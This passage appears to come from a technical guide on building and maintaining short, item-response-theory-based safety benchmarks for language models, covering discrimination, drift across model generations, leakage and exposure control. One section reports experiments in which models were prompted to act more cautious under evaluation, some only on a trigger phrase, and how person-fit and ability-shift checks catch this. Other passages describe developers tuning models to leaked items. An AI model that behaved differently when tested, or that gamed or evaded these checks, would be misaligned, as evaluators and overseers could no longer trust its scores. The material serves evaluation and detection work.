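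Veldkamp and Verschoor tested more refined versions of this idea, including one that reduces each item's information according to its standard error, with the largest reductions for the items at the top of the list. The benefit was smaller than they expected. But one of their item pools was calibrated on 41,500 people, which left little error to correct, so the method might help more when items are calibrated on a few dozen language models.

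Changing the selection rule can also help. Olea and colleagues tried ignoring discrimination and giving each person the item whose difficulty was closest to their estimated ability. This almost eliminated the bias towards overestimated items but made the ability estimates much less accurate. Choosing items nearly at random early in the test and relying more on information later was a better compromise. It lowered the share of overestimated items by between 5% and 10% at most ability levels, with no loss of accuracy.

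### Comparing with random sets and reporting stability

Random sets of the same size are a useful check because luck with the calibration models doesn't affect which items they contain. The comparison is fair only if both kinds of set go through the same steps, as they did in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. If the chosen set does not clearly beat most of the random ones on held-out models, its high discrimination values are no reason to prefer it.

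It also helps to report how much the chosen set depends on the calibration models. The evaluator can split the models into two halves, choose 25 items with each, and count how many appear in both sets. With 400 equally good items, luck alone would produce an overlap of 25 × 25/400, or about 1.6 items. An overlap of two or three would therefore suggest that the ranking is mostly noise, while 15 would suggest that some items do separate models better than others.

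The halves should have no models in common. Two random calibration sets that each contain 75% of the models share, on average, three quarters of their members, so many of the same items will look good in both, even if this is due to chance results from the shared models.

A test can be good even if the overlap is low. If a pool has 100 items that are about equally good, selecting items separately on two halves of the models may produce quite different sets that rank new models equally well. The evaluator can still use such a test if it does well on held-out models, but should not describe its 25 items as the best in the pool or draw strong conclusions from the discrimination of any one item.

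## Whether discrimination carries over to new models

The losses in the previous section appear even when the new models resemble the old ones. But next year's models may come from other companies, score far higher or lower than any calibration model, or have had a kind of safety training that did not exist when the evaluator calibrated the items.

### What item response theory promises

Item response theory gives a reason to expect item properties to carry over. In the 2PL, the logarithm of the odds of passing an item is

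log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

In the two-parameter logistic model, the log-odds of a correct answer to an item rise in a straight line with ability, and the slope a is the item's discrimination. Weak models fall on the lower part of this line and strong models on the upper part, so both groups should give the same slope. Psychometricians call this parameter invariance.

Invariance holds only if the 2PL describes both groups with the same line for each item and the evaluator puts both sets of estimates on one scale, a step called linking. It applies to the true values of a and b, not to estimates inflated by chance.

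A good fit to the old models can't show that the same lines will describe new ones. One trait may not be enough even for the old models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, analysed five capability benchmarks, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each. They chose the number of dimensions by how well each fit predicted withheld responses. The number ranged from 8 for WinoGrande to 128 for BBH and MMLU. Many of these dimensions may be small, but a single scale leaves a lot out.

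If a pool measures several traits, an item's slope, a, on a single scale depends on which traits vary most among the calibration models. For example, to refuse a harmful request disguised as fiction, a model has to see through the disguise and be willing to refuse. If the calibration models differ mainly in how well they see through disguises, the item will have a high a. If the new models all see through disguises and differ only in how readily they refuse, the same item may have a much lower a.

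### A change of unit

The simplest change in a is harmless and comes only from the scale's unit, one standard deviation of ability in the group tested. Suppose a new group of models has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the old scale. If an evaluator fits the items to the new group alone, the new scale is related to the old one by

θ* = (θ − 1.5) / 0.6  a* = 0.6a  b* = (b − 1.5) / 0.6

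An item with a = 2 and b = 1 on the old scale has a* = 1.2 and b* = −0.83 on the new one. A model at θ = 2.1 moves to θ* = 1, and its chance of passing is 90% on both scales. The item separates any given pair of models as well as it did before, even though its a value is lower.

A change of unit multiplies every item's discrimination, a, by the same factor, so the order of the items stays the same. If the new values are all about 0.6 times the old ones, apart from estimation error, only the unit has changed. If some items keep their old value while others drop to a tenth of it, the items themselves have changed in how well they separate models.

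The smaller spread still makes the new models harder to separate. The item's maximum information is 1.2²/4 = 0.36 in the new unit, compared with 1 in the old unit. Separating the new models as clearly as the old ones would therefore take about 2.8 times as many such items, even if the items' difficulties suited the new models perfectly.

### A move along the scale

The items' difficulties often won't suit the new models. In the opening example, the steep item (a = 2, b = 0) gave about a quarter as much information at θ = 3 as the shallow one (a = 0.5, b = 0). The shallow item gives more information above about θ = 2.2.

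The steep item loses most of its information well before that point. It gives 1 unit of information about an average old model, at θ = 0, but only 0.18 about an average new model, at θ = 1.5. A test of 16 such items has a standard error of 0.25 for the average old model and 0.59 for the average new one. The new models' abilities have a standard deviation of only 0.6, so about half of the variation in their estimated abilities would be noise. The short test therefore measures new models poorly even though parameter invariance holds exactly in this example.

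The remedy is to go back to the pool and choose harder items, or to use an adaptive test, which does so automatically. But there is little data on those items, because only about 10 of the 144 calibration models lie above θ = 1.5 if abilities are normally distributed. The slopes of the items that would best separate the next generation are therefore among the least precisely estimated.

Newer models mostly score higher on capability tests, but they could move in either direction on a refusal scale, because developers try to reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal. A safety evaluator should therefore keep items at both ends of the scale.

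### An item that behaves differently

An item can also show differential item functioning (DIF) between older and newer models, meaning that an older and a newer model of equal ability have different chances of passing it.

Suppose a short test has 25 harmful requests, all with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty b = 0, and 10 of them are disguised as fiction. A developer then trains new models on thousands of such disguises. An old model with ability θ = 0 refuses half of the plain requests and half of the disguised ones. A new model also refuses half of the 15 plain requests, but it refuses 88% of the disguised ones. For new models, the difficulty of the disguised items has fallen from 0 to −1. The new model's expected pass rate on the whole test is 65%, compared with 50% for the old model, and its estimated ability is about 0.3 instead of 0, although it is no safer on the plain requests.

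Discrimination can change as well. If the training makes every new model refuse disguised requests, no matter how the model handles plain ones, items with disguised requests no longer separate new models. API filters, which gave two recent models perfect scores on AIR-BENCH Live, could have the same effect on the topics they block. An item's discrimination could turn negative if the best new models give safe partial answers that the judge counts as failures.

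An evaluator can detect differential item functioning (DIF) only by comparing an item with other items. If training made every item easier by the same amount, the responses would look the same as if the new models had higher ability. The evaluator therefore needs some items that behave as they did before. The evaluator can handle a change of unit or a shift along the scale with the old parameters, but needs new responses to any item with DIF.

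### What researchers have tested

The two safety studies tested their items only on models drawn at random from the same collection as the calibration models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) has the most useful results for unseen model families and stronger models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* covers translated items. The studies of these larger shifts all used capability benchmarks.

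| What is new | Study | Type of benchmark | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly held-out models | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues; Spagliardi and colleagues | Safety | Very short chosen tests usually beat random sets |
| Model family | Bowyer and colleagues | Capability | The best method's rank correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.91 |
| Share of items that favour some families | Zheng and Yang | Capability | On four of five benchmarks, 31–47% of nearly tied pairs changed order |
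| Stronger models | Bowyer and colleagues | Capability | The best method's error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points |
| Language of the items | *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* | Capability | Discrimination correlated at only about 0.10 between languages |

Random splits are the easiest of these tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek V4 Pro, so each random calibration group contains both old and new models. It also usually contains models from the same family as a held-out model. When one of the 36 Qwen models is held out, the calibration group includes about 26 of the others on average.

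Both teams warn that their results may not hold for other models, but their recommendations are slightly at odds with this warning. Spagliardi and colleagues consider fixed tests well suited to repeated evaluation "across evolving model families", which assumes that the items will keep working. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest using short tests to detect changes from fine-tuning, compression or a new system prompt. That seems safer, since a slightly altered version of a calibrated model will often respond much as the original did. It would be riskier after fine-tuning that targets the behaviour the items test.

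### Unseen model families

Bowyer and colleagues used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Using data from 30 models, they chose a tenth of each benchmark's items and predicted other models' full scores. In one experiment, they held out one whole model family at a time (Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama or 01.AI).

The paper's best method repeats two steps to pick items. It looks for an item whose results are very informative about the full score, which is close to looking for high discrimination, and it penalises items that duplicate those already chosen. A regression then predicts the full score from the results, using pairs of items as well as single ones.

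Holding out the family made little difference to this method. Its error stayed at 1.9 points, and its rank correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.91. Part of that fall probably comes from the test itself, because models within one family may be harder to rank. The rank correlation for random sets, which don't depend on the calibration models, also fell, from 0.86 to 0.85. For gp-IRT, a method from tinyBenchmarks that uses item response theory, it fell from 0.90 to 0.86.

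This is encouraging, but it is a fairly weak test, because developers train on overlapping data and copy one another's methods, so an "unseen" family may behave much like the old ones. Refusal could also vary more between companies than knowledge does, since each company writes its own refusal rules. Repeating the experiment on the safety data would need no new responses.

High rank correlations can also hide items that favour particular families. Zheng and Yang looked for these items in five steps:

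1. Divide the models into two halves, so that no publisher has models in both.
2. On one half, fit a multidimensional response model without telling it which family each model belongs to.
3. For each item, measure how much better or worse each family does than the fit predicts.
4. Keep the half of the items on which families differ least, preserving the benchmark's balance of topics and difficulty.
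5. Score the other half of the models on these items, then swap the two halves and repeat.

They compared the result with 1,000 random sets of the same size and balance. The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of all model pairs from different families changed order. Pairs within one percentage point of each other were much less stable. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of them changed order, compared with 18.5% for a typical random set. The rate for these close pairs exceeded that of random sets by 17 to 29 percentage points on four benchmarks, but not on WinoGrande.

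Discrimination values do not reveal this problem. When Zheng and Yang also matched the random sets on a measure of discrimination, the excess on those four benchmarks was still 14 to 24 points. Two sets of items can therefore separate models equally sharply but rank two similar models differently.

Family differences explain only part of the effect. Nearly tied models from the same family also changed order about 10 points more often than expected. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. An item that favours one family may test a skill that the family really has, so it is not necessarily unfair. But the result is a reason for caution about safety rankings, where near ties are common, as on Anthropic Red Team.

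### Stronger models

The most worrying result comes from a split of the leaderboard data in which Bowyer and colleagues learned from 30 models in the bottom half of the ranking and tested on the top 30%. The table compares this with an ordinary split, in which both groups cover the full range. Errors are in points of the full score.

| Method | Error, ordinary split | Error, stronger models | Rank correlation, ordinary split | Rank correlation, stronger models |
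|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, non-duplicate items with regression | 1.9 | 11.4 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets with regression | 2.5 | 11.3 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 4.3 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Random items, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Random items with AIPW | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The method that did best on familiar models was one of the worst on new ones, while a plain average over random items did about equally well on both. Drawing the 30 models from the bottom 70%, which left no gap between the two groups, helped only a little. The best method's error was still 8.6 points.

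The errors on stronger models also seem to be mostly in the same direction. When errors are normally distributed around zero, the average absolute error is about 80% of the root-mean-square error shown in the table, as it was on the ordinary split. On stronger models it was 93%, so most predictions must have missed by a similar amount. The likely cause is that a regression pulls its predictions towards the scores it was fitted to. Bowyer and colleagues noticed a milder form of this on the ordinary split, where the method scored the best models too low and the worst too high. They advise against using such item sets on models much better or worse than the ones that supplied the data.

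The table suggests that the regression causes much of the error. The best of 10,000 random sets is still a set of random items, but the error was 11.3 points with a regression, against 3.8 for a plain average. Item selection can also fail. Anchor Points takes a weighted average over representative items, without a regression, and its error still more than doubled. Items that represented their clusters well among weak models evidently did so less well among strong ones.

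Fonseca Rivera and colleagues convert short-test results into full scores with a flexible regression fitted to the calibration models. For a new model outside the range of those models, the conversion would be a guess, because the regression has no data there. Spagliardi and colleagues avoid this step by ranking models on θ or on their results on the chosen items, so only changes in how the items behave on new models could affect their method.

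The gp-IRT result offers some support for invariance, since curves fitted to weak models helped predict strong ones with an error of 4.3 points. But gp-IRT chooses items that represent the whole range of fitted parameters, and it mixes the curves' predictions with a weighted average of the model's actual results. So the result doesn't show how well a test made of the 25 items with the highest discrimination would work.

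Random sampling also looks better here than it would in a very short test, because a tenth of a large benchmark is hundreds of items. With only 25 items, chance error would remove much of random sampling's advantage on stronger models.

The last method in the table comes from Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) for predicting stronger models from weaker ones. Its full name is augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. The evaluator gives the new model a random set of items and fits a regression that predicts its result on each item from the old models' results on the same item. The estimate of the full score is

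average on the items asked + u × (average prediction on the items not asked − average prediction on the items asked)

where u is the share of the benchmark that the evaluator did not ask. Suppose a model answers 100 of 1,000 items and passes 80% of them. The regression predicts an average of 78% on those items and 74% on the rest, so the random set was slightly easy. The estimate is 80 + 0.9 × (74 − 78), or 76.4%.

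AIPW works on stronger models because the evaluator fits its regression to each new model's own answers, and because the random set keeps the estimate close to the truth even when the predictions are poor. Its error on stronger models was the lowest in the table, although the difference from a plain average was within the margin of uncertainty. On familiar models, it was clearly less accurate than the best method. An evaluator who expects a new model to differ from the old ones can use AIPW to protect against a large error, but gives up some accuracy.

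### The same items in another language

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* keeps the models the same and changes the language of the items. About 100 models answered MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, in 11 languages, and a selection of MMLU questions in 7. Fitting the item parameters separately for each language shows how much they depend on an item's wording and on how well the models know the language.

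Discrimination was the least stable parameter. On MGSM, an item's difficulty in one language correlated with its difficulty in another at 0.48 on average, but discrimination correlated at only 0.10. Estimation error can't explain such a low figure, because when the researchers split the models into two halves of 51 models each and fitted the same language on both, the discrimination values correlated at 0.61.

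The figure of 0.61 measures how well discrimination carries over between two groups of similar models. Even with about 50 models in each group, the order of the items is only partly reproducible, and an item near the top of one group's list can easily be in the middle of the other's.

Unstable discrimination did not always lead to poor item selection. The researchers kept the half of the items that were most informative in one language and checked whether those items ranked held-out models correctly in another.

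- On MGSM, selection with the one-parameter model gave a rank correlation of 0.95 and selection with the 2PL gave 0.96. Even a random half of the items did about as well within a single language.
- On MMLU, the one-parameter model gave 0.88, the 2PL 0.78 and the three-parameter model 0.73.

Most of the loss on MMLU came from the 2PL's difficulty values. Selecting by these alone, without the discrimination values, already lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.80, so the result is weaker evidence for ignoring discrimination than it seems. Choosing items by their average pass rate worked as well as the one-parameter model. The MMLU sets were also small, with about 33 items kept in each, so we can infer little about large pools from these figures.

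The study also tested individual items for differential item functioning, using the items with the most stable difficulty ranks as a fixed reference. Difficulty differed significantly from English for 48% of the tested MGSM items and 32% of the MMLU items. On MMLU, the share ranged from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili. The researchers didn't test discrimination this way because they could not find a set of items with stable discrimination to use as the reference.

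A new generation of models is a different kind of change from a new language, and may well be a smaller one. But the result shows that discrimination can disappear while difficulty partly carries over, even for questions meant to be identical. A safety evaluator who translates a short English test should therefore expect to recalibrate it.

### Choosing items without relying on past models

If past models are a poor guide, an evaluator could choose items by their content instead. *Scales++* argues for this approach, calling it a "fragile assumption" that future models will fail in the same ways as their predecessors. In its method, GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. An algorithm then groups items with similar demands and picks one from each group.

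Scoring doesn't use past models either. The new model's results on the chosen items show how its success falls as each demand rises, and 16 separate curves predict its results on the remaining items. The final score combines these predictions with a weighted average of the actual results. Preparing the items cost less than an eighteenth as much as it did for the compared methods that rely on past models.

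Items chosen by content can't reflect the quirks of a calibration group, which is an advantage for a new benchmark that no model has answered yet. But they may not separate new models, because every new model may pass even a demanding question. The ratings also come from a single model, and its criteria for what makes a question demanding may be wrong. On refusal tests, this approach would be a finer version of the quotas by type of harm.

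A compromise is to rely on the older models that most resemble the new one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, give each new model ten items, find the older models with the most similar answers, and use only those models to choose 10 to 30 more items. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the average error by 31% compared with the best existing method they tried.

The method is motivated by evidence that items chosen to represent a benchmark for one group of models represent it less well for another. On HellaSwag, the average distance between an item and its representative rose from 10.09 for the first group to 12.48 for the second. However, the two groups came from a random split, and an algorithm had picked the representatives to minimise that distance for the first group. Some increase was therefore bound to occur even without any real difference between the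 groups. The method is also least useful for a truly new kind of model, where the problem is worst, because there are no closely related models to learn from.

### A test split by release date

To find out directly whether safety items still separate new models, researchers would need to calibrate the items on older models and test them on newer ones. Neither safety study did this. Bowyer and colleagues didn't either, because they defined their stronger models by score, and a higher-scoring model isn't necessarily newer.

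The data for such a test already exist. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released responses from models of several generations, all scored with the same judges, so a difference between old and new models would not come from a change of judge. The test could run as follows:

1. Sort the models by release date, keeping different versions of the same weights together.
2. Calibrate the items on the oldest 75% of models, choose 25 items, and fix both the items and the formula that converts results into full scores.
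3. Test the newest 25%, and compare the chosen items with random sets of the same size on those same models.
4. Repeat with earlier cut-off dates, to see how quickly any advantage fades.
5. Fit the items to the newer models separately, link the two scales, and compare each item's old and new values of a.

Using 75% and 25% keeps the groups the same size as in the original random splits, so a smaller calibration group can't explain a worse result. The comparison with random sets in step 3 matters because newer models may have closer scores, which would lower the rank correlation of any short test even if no item had changed.

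The results would also show what kind of change occurred. If the values of a agree after linking but the chosen items no longer beat random ones, the models have probably moved outside the range the items measure well, and switching to harder or easier items from the same pool may be enough. If the values of a disagree, the items themselves work differently for the new models.

Step 5 needs a realistic standard because the newest quarter of the cohort has at most 48 models, too few to estimate slopes precisely. In the language study, discrimination correlated at only 0.61 between two groups of 51 similar models. A correlation of 0.5 between old and new safety models would be a good result, while one near 0.1 would mean that the old values were almost useless for choosing items. The judges and priors differ between the studies, so 0.61 is only a rough guide. The evaluator should also use the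 safety data to calculate the correlation between two random groups of models, the same sizes as the old and new groups.

The same design would suit agent tests, which evaluate a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. An evaluator could calibrate tasks on runs with some scaffolds and test them on runs with others. Keeping the models the same while changing the scaffold would show whether a task's discrimination depends partly on the scaffold.

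## Maintaining the item set as items leak and models change

Items that separate today's new models can stop doing so later, partly because evaluators keep using them. Evaluators run a fixed 25-item test on every model and checkpoint, so its items get far more use than the rest of the pool. Each run through a company's API also gives the company the prompts. The prompts can then end up in training data, or developers can adjust a model until it passes them.

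A few leaked items distort a short test much more than a long one. Suppose a test has 25 items, all with a = 2 and b = 0, and a model passes 13. Its developer then trains it to pass five of the items it failed and changes nothing else. The ability estimate rises from 0.04 to 0.45, about two standard errors. On a full pool of 1,000 items, five extra passes would add half a percentage point to the pass rate.

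Choosing items by discrimination also makes the test easier to guess. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, notes that picking the most informative items gives the best precision but shows developers which tasks the evaluator finds informative. When the item parameters are public, anyone can sort the pool by discrimination (a) and work out roughly which items a short test will contain. Companies do tune to known lists. According to the same chapter, scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, jumped after its first release because the companies had learned which indicators it counted.

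A leak doesn't always change the results, though. *LeakScale* (2026) separates whether a model saw an item in training from how much that changed its score. It measures the change experimentally by dividing families of items into balanced groups and controlling which groups the model sees. A model can see an item without behaving any differently, or pick up a benchmark-specific habit without any matching text in its training data. Searching that data for copies of the prompts can therefore overstate or understate the effect on scores.

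### The 1994 leak of the adaptive GRE

The best-known leak of an adaptive test involved the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which US graduate schools use for admissions. In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the new computerised version once each and memorise as many questions as they could. *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that they came back with 70–80% of the questions. The test ran almost every day, and its producer, Educational Testing Service (ETS), did not replace all the questions between sittings.

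ETS suspended the test for the last week of December and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. It said there was no evidence that anyone's results had been compromised. It also sued Kaplan, which paid $150,000 to settle and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again, according to Viadero (1998) in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*. Viadero puts the number of test-takers at 22.

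*ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, reports that the Kaplan employees' tests overlapped heavily, even though adaptive selection was supposed to keep students from seeing the same questions. According to FairTest, ETS's president called the overlap a major concern and conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

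AI developers don't need good memorisers, because an API log can record every prompt word for word.

### Limiting how often each item appears

An item's exposure rate is the share of test-takers who see it. Choosing the most informative item at every step gives a few steep items very high exposure rates and leaves many others unused. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, says this is why operational tests rarely use this rule alone.

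The Sympson–Hetter method, proposed in 1985, sets a maximum exposure rate and holds back items that would exceed it:

1. Simulate many adaptive tests and record how often the algorithm selects each item.
2. Give each item a probability K, equal to the maximum exposure rate divided by the item's selection rate, or 1 if that is smaller.
3. In the live test, give a selected item with probability K, and otherwise move on to the next best item.
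4. Repeat the simulation with these values until the exposure rates settle, because holding back popular items makes the algorithm select others more often.

If the algorithm would select an item for 80% of test-takers and the maximum is 20%, K is 0.25. Many test-takers therefore get a less informative item. *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* (2003) found a clear trade-off between controlling exposure and measuring precisely. The method also does little to increase the use of items that the algorithm rarely selects. In simulations with reading passages, *Strategies for controlling testlet exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing systems* found that the method kept exposure below the maximum but made very poor use of the item pool.

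In *a-stratified multistage computerized adaptive testing*, Chang and Ying (1999) proposed saving the steepest items for late in the test. Han gives the example of a nine-item test drawn from a pool of 90 items. The evaluator sorts the pool by discrimination (*a*) into three groups of 30. The algorithm then takes the first three items from the group with the lowest values, the next three from the middle group and the last three from the highest, each time picking the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

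A steep item separates models well only when their ability is near its difficulty, so using it late in the test, when the ability estimate is more accurate, wastes less of its discrimination.

The groups can end up unbalanced in difficulty, because steep items are often difficult too. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated 30-item tests from pools of 250 items in which steepness and difficulty correlated at 0.5. The typical error in the ability estimates was 0.302. When they first sorted the items by difficulty and spread each block of similarly difficult items across the groups, the error fell to 0.291 and exposure became 74% less uneven. Gu, Ling and Qu (2019), in *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, add that the method can leave steep items underused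 even late in the test, and that taking more items from the steepest groups improves precision.

Lim and Han (2025), in *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations*, measured how much longer tests become when they use more of the item pool. They simulated 50,000 test-takers on a pool of 360 items and stopped each test at a standard error of 0.2 or after 48 items. Always choosing the most informative item took 33.7 items on average and left 35.6% of the pool unused. Plain a-stratification left 20.3% unused, and the best of their modified versions, which added random choice among the top candidates, left 5.0% unused. The modified versions needed 41 to 43 items, about a quarter more than always choosing the most informative item, for nearly the same precision.

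These methods suit safety tests less well. In a ten-item test, much of the advantage over random items comes from the steepest ones, so holding them back would give up much of the benefit. For language models, the share of the pool each developer has seen also matters more than the number of models that have had an item. If an evaluator draws 25 random items from a pool of 1,000 for each of 40 runs on one developer's models, the developer will have seen about 64% of the pool and, on average, the same share of the next test. It would have seen all of a fixed test after one run, so rotation helps, but only for a while. Evaluators could log which items each developer has received and use the log to decide when to stop using an item with that developer.

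### Private items and the public–private gap

An evaluator can publish some items and keep others private. A model tuned to the public items should do better on them than on the private ones. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, built this check into a reasoning benchmark from Meta with 615 public and 205 private problems. They estimate each model's ability separately on the two sets, using the same fitted item parameters, and plan to review any model whose two estimates differ by more than two standard errors. They publish only aggregate results for the private problems.

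They also have an unusually good baseline, because they ran 47 configurations of 22 models before publishing any of the problems. No model could have trained on the problems, so any gap between the public and private sets came from chance or from real differences between the sets. The median gap was 0.13 on the ability scale, and 5% of gaps were above about 0.45.

This baseline suggests that the two-standard-error rule is too strict. On all 820 problems, the 95% interval for most models was about ±0.05. If precision depends only on the number of problems, the standard error of the public–private gap is about 0.06, and the rule would flag any gap above 0.12. The median gap was larger than that, so the rule would have flagged more than half of the configurations before any leak was possible. This is probably because the standard errors count five judges' scores for the same answers as independent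 evidence. It would be safer to take the cut-off from the baseline and review models whose public estimate is more than 0.45 above their private one. That cut-off would miss moderate tuning, even though differences of about 0.1 can affect the ranking.

Safety evaluators can measure a baseline in the same way by running a set of models before they publish anything. They also need enough items to detect a gap like the one in the earlier example, where the developer had tuned the model to pass a fifth of the test and so raised its estimate by about 0.4. Detecting a gap of that size 80% of the time, with a cut-off of two standard errors, takes about 100 steep, well-matched items in each set. Evaluators can't make up for having too few items by repeating them. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) counts all the responses to one item, including responses to reworded versions, as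 a single observation.

Private items also go out of date as models improve. Patel and colleagues cite a study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks showed saturation, meaning that scores had bunched near the top. Keeping the test set private did not protect against this, although expert-written benchmarks lasted longer than crowdsourced ones.

### Limiting what scores reveal

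Developers can learn about private items from the scores alone. Suppose a company changes only how its model handles fraud requests, and the model's score on a private 25-item test rises from 18 to 20. The company now knows that the test contains fraud items and that the change worked on two of them. After enough submissions, it can fit its model to the test without seeing the prompts.

The Ladder algorithm, which Blum and Hardt published in 2015, limits this by releasing a new score only when a submission beats the best score so far by a required margin. In the version that Stanford AIMS Lab describes, the evaluator adds random noise to the margin and rounds the published score. If the best score is 80% and the margin is about 2 points, the evaluator still reports 80% for a submission that scores 81%.

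That works for a leaderboard, but a safety evaluator can't use it for published results, because a new model that scored 60% would also get the old 80%. The chapter's other rule, the noise-gated holdout, is a better fit:

1. Score the model on a public reference set and on a private set.
2. Add random noise to the private score.
3. If the two scores are within a set margin, publish only the public score.
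4. If they are further apart, publish the noisy private score.

With the settings in the chapter, the noise alone triggers step 4 about 5% of the time for a model that does equally well on both sets, so developers learn about the private items roughly 20 times more slowly. But the margin also has to allow for sampling error. If a model passes 80% of such requests, its score on 100 private items has a standard error of 4 points, so a margin of 3 points would often reveal the private score even when the model does equally well on both sets. The evaluator should still give the exact scores to whoever decides on the model's release.

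Replacing leaked items with similar new ones also leaves the test predictable. If every version contains many harmful requests disguised as fiction, developers can train on that kind of disguise without seeing the current items. The chapter recommends using incident reports and coverage audits to shift the mix of items towards harms that the test has neglected. It also derives a best test size by giving equal weight to the noise in the scores and the information that developers gain. That size grows roughly with the square root of the replacement rate, so doubling the rate makes the best test about 40% longer. The equal weighting is arbitrary, so this is only a rough guide.

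### When a model's responses may not be typical

Test results can also be misleading if a model behaves differently during the test than in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested three checks for this, two of which rely on the fitted item curves.

Person-fit measures how plausible a model's pattern of passes and fails is at its estimated ability. The statistic they use, l_z, starts from the log-likelihood of the responses:

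l = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / standard deviation of l

Suppose a test has two easy items (difficulty b = −1) and two hard ones (b = 1), all with discrimination a = 2. A model that passes only the easy items and a model that passes only the hard ones have the same pass rate and the same estimated ability, θ = 0, so you could not detect the reversed pattern from either measure. The person-fit statistic l_z would distinguish them, because it is 0.7 for the usual pattern and −5.4 for the reversed one.

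In the experiment, system prompts told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made them look safer than they normally are. Some prompts applied to every item, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The cut-off for l_z flagged 10% of 171 normal models.

| Check | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
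| Person-fit | Item parameters | Flagged 90% of runs with caution in one category, 97% with a trigger phrase and 35% with caution on every item |
| Ability shift | An earlier estimate of the model's ability | Flagged 84% of runs with caution on every item |
| Response fingerprint | Stored responses from the model | Identified 13 of 14 distinct models |

The person-fit check misses most uniform caution because a model that is more careful on every item looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. Comparing the model's ability estimate with an earlier one works much better, because uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for selective caution. Together, the two checks caught 94–97% of the runs of each type, but using both raises the false-alarm rate because a normal model can fail either one.

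These detection rates come from only about 30 runs of each type, and all the models were following a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade the checks, which would probably be harder to catch. False alarms also matter when manipulation is rare. If one run in 100 is manipulated and person-fit catches 90% of such runs, only about 8% of the flagged runs will be real cases. A flag is therefore enough reason to test the model again, but not to make an accusation.

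Person-fit checks are much weaker on adaptive tests because these tests mostly use items that the model has close to a 50% chance of passing. On such items, neither a pass nor a fail is surprising. Checking person-fit requires some items that are clearly too easy or too hard for the model, and a random sample of the pool will usually contain both.

The fingerprint check compares responses item by item with ones collected earlier. It can reveal that a company has changed the model behind an API name, even if the ability estimate is the same. In one case, an endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling. But TruthfulQA scores also vary a lot between ordinary runs of the same endpoint, so the check is more reliable with baselines from the same endpoint or a more stable judge.

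A newly released model has no earlier ability estimate or stored responses, so at first the evaluator can use only person-fit checks. The model may fail these for an innocent reason, such as safety training that makes some items behave differently. If many new models have odd results on the same items, the items have probably changed. If only one model does, the evaluator should look more closely at that model.

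### A maintenance routine

To keep a short test working, an evaluator needs regular data on items outside it. For a pool of about 1,000 items, the routine could run as follows:

1. Give every new model the short test and a random sample of 100 other items from the pool.
2. Check its person-fit, and compare the score that the short test predicts with the score on the random sample.
3. Every few months, use anchor items to put the new models on the old scale. Anchors are items that the evaluator keeps unchanged and private from one round to the next.
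4. Test each item for drift, which is a change in how it behaves at a given ability.
5. Refit the item parameters using old and new models together.
6. Retire leaked or drifted items, and replace them with items of the same type of harm and similar difficulty.

This takes 125 prompts per model instead of 1,000, but it produces data slowly. If 40 new models arrive in a quarter, each item outside the short test gets only about four responses from the random samples. Four responses per item may be enough to detect a change across a whole category of harm, but not a change in one item's discrimination. The evaluator should therefore run the full pool on a few new models each quarter, preferably from different companies.

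### Linking the scales and finding drift

Linking finds the constants A and B that convert a scale fitted to new models alone back to the old one:

θ(old) = Aθ(new) + B  b(old) = Ab(new) + B  a(old) = a(new) / A

The simplest method compares the anchors' difficulties on the two scales. A is their standard deviation on the old scale divided by their standard deviation on the new one, and B makes the averages match. In the table, A is 0.6 and B is 1.5, calculated from the first four anchors.

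| Anchor | Old difficulty | Difficulty fitted to new models | Converted to the old scale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −2.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | −2.5 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

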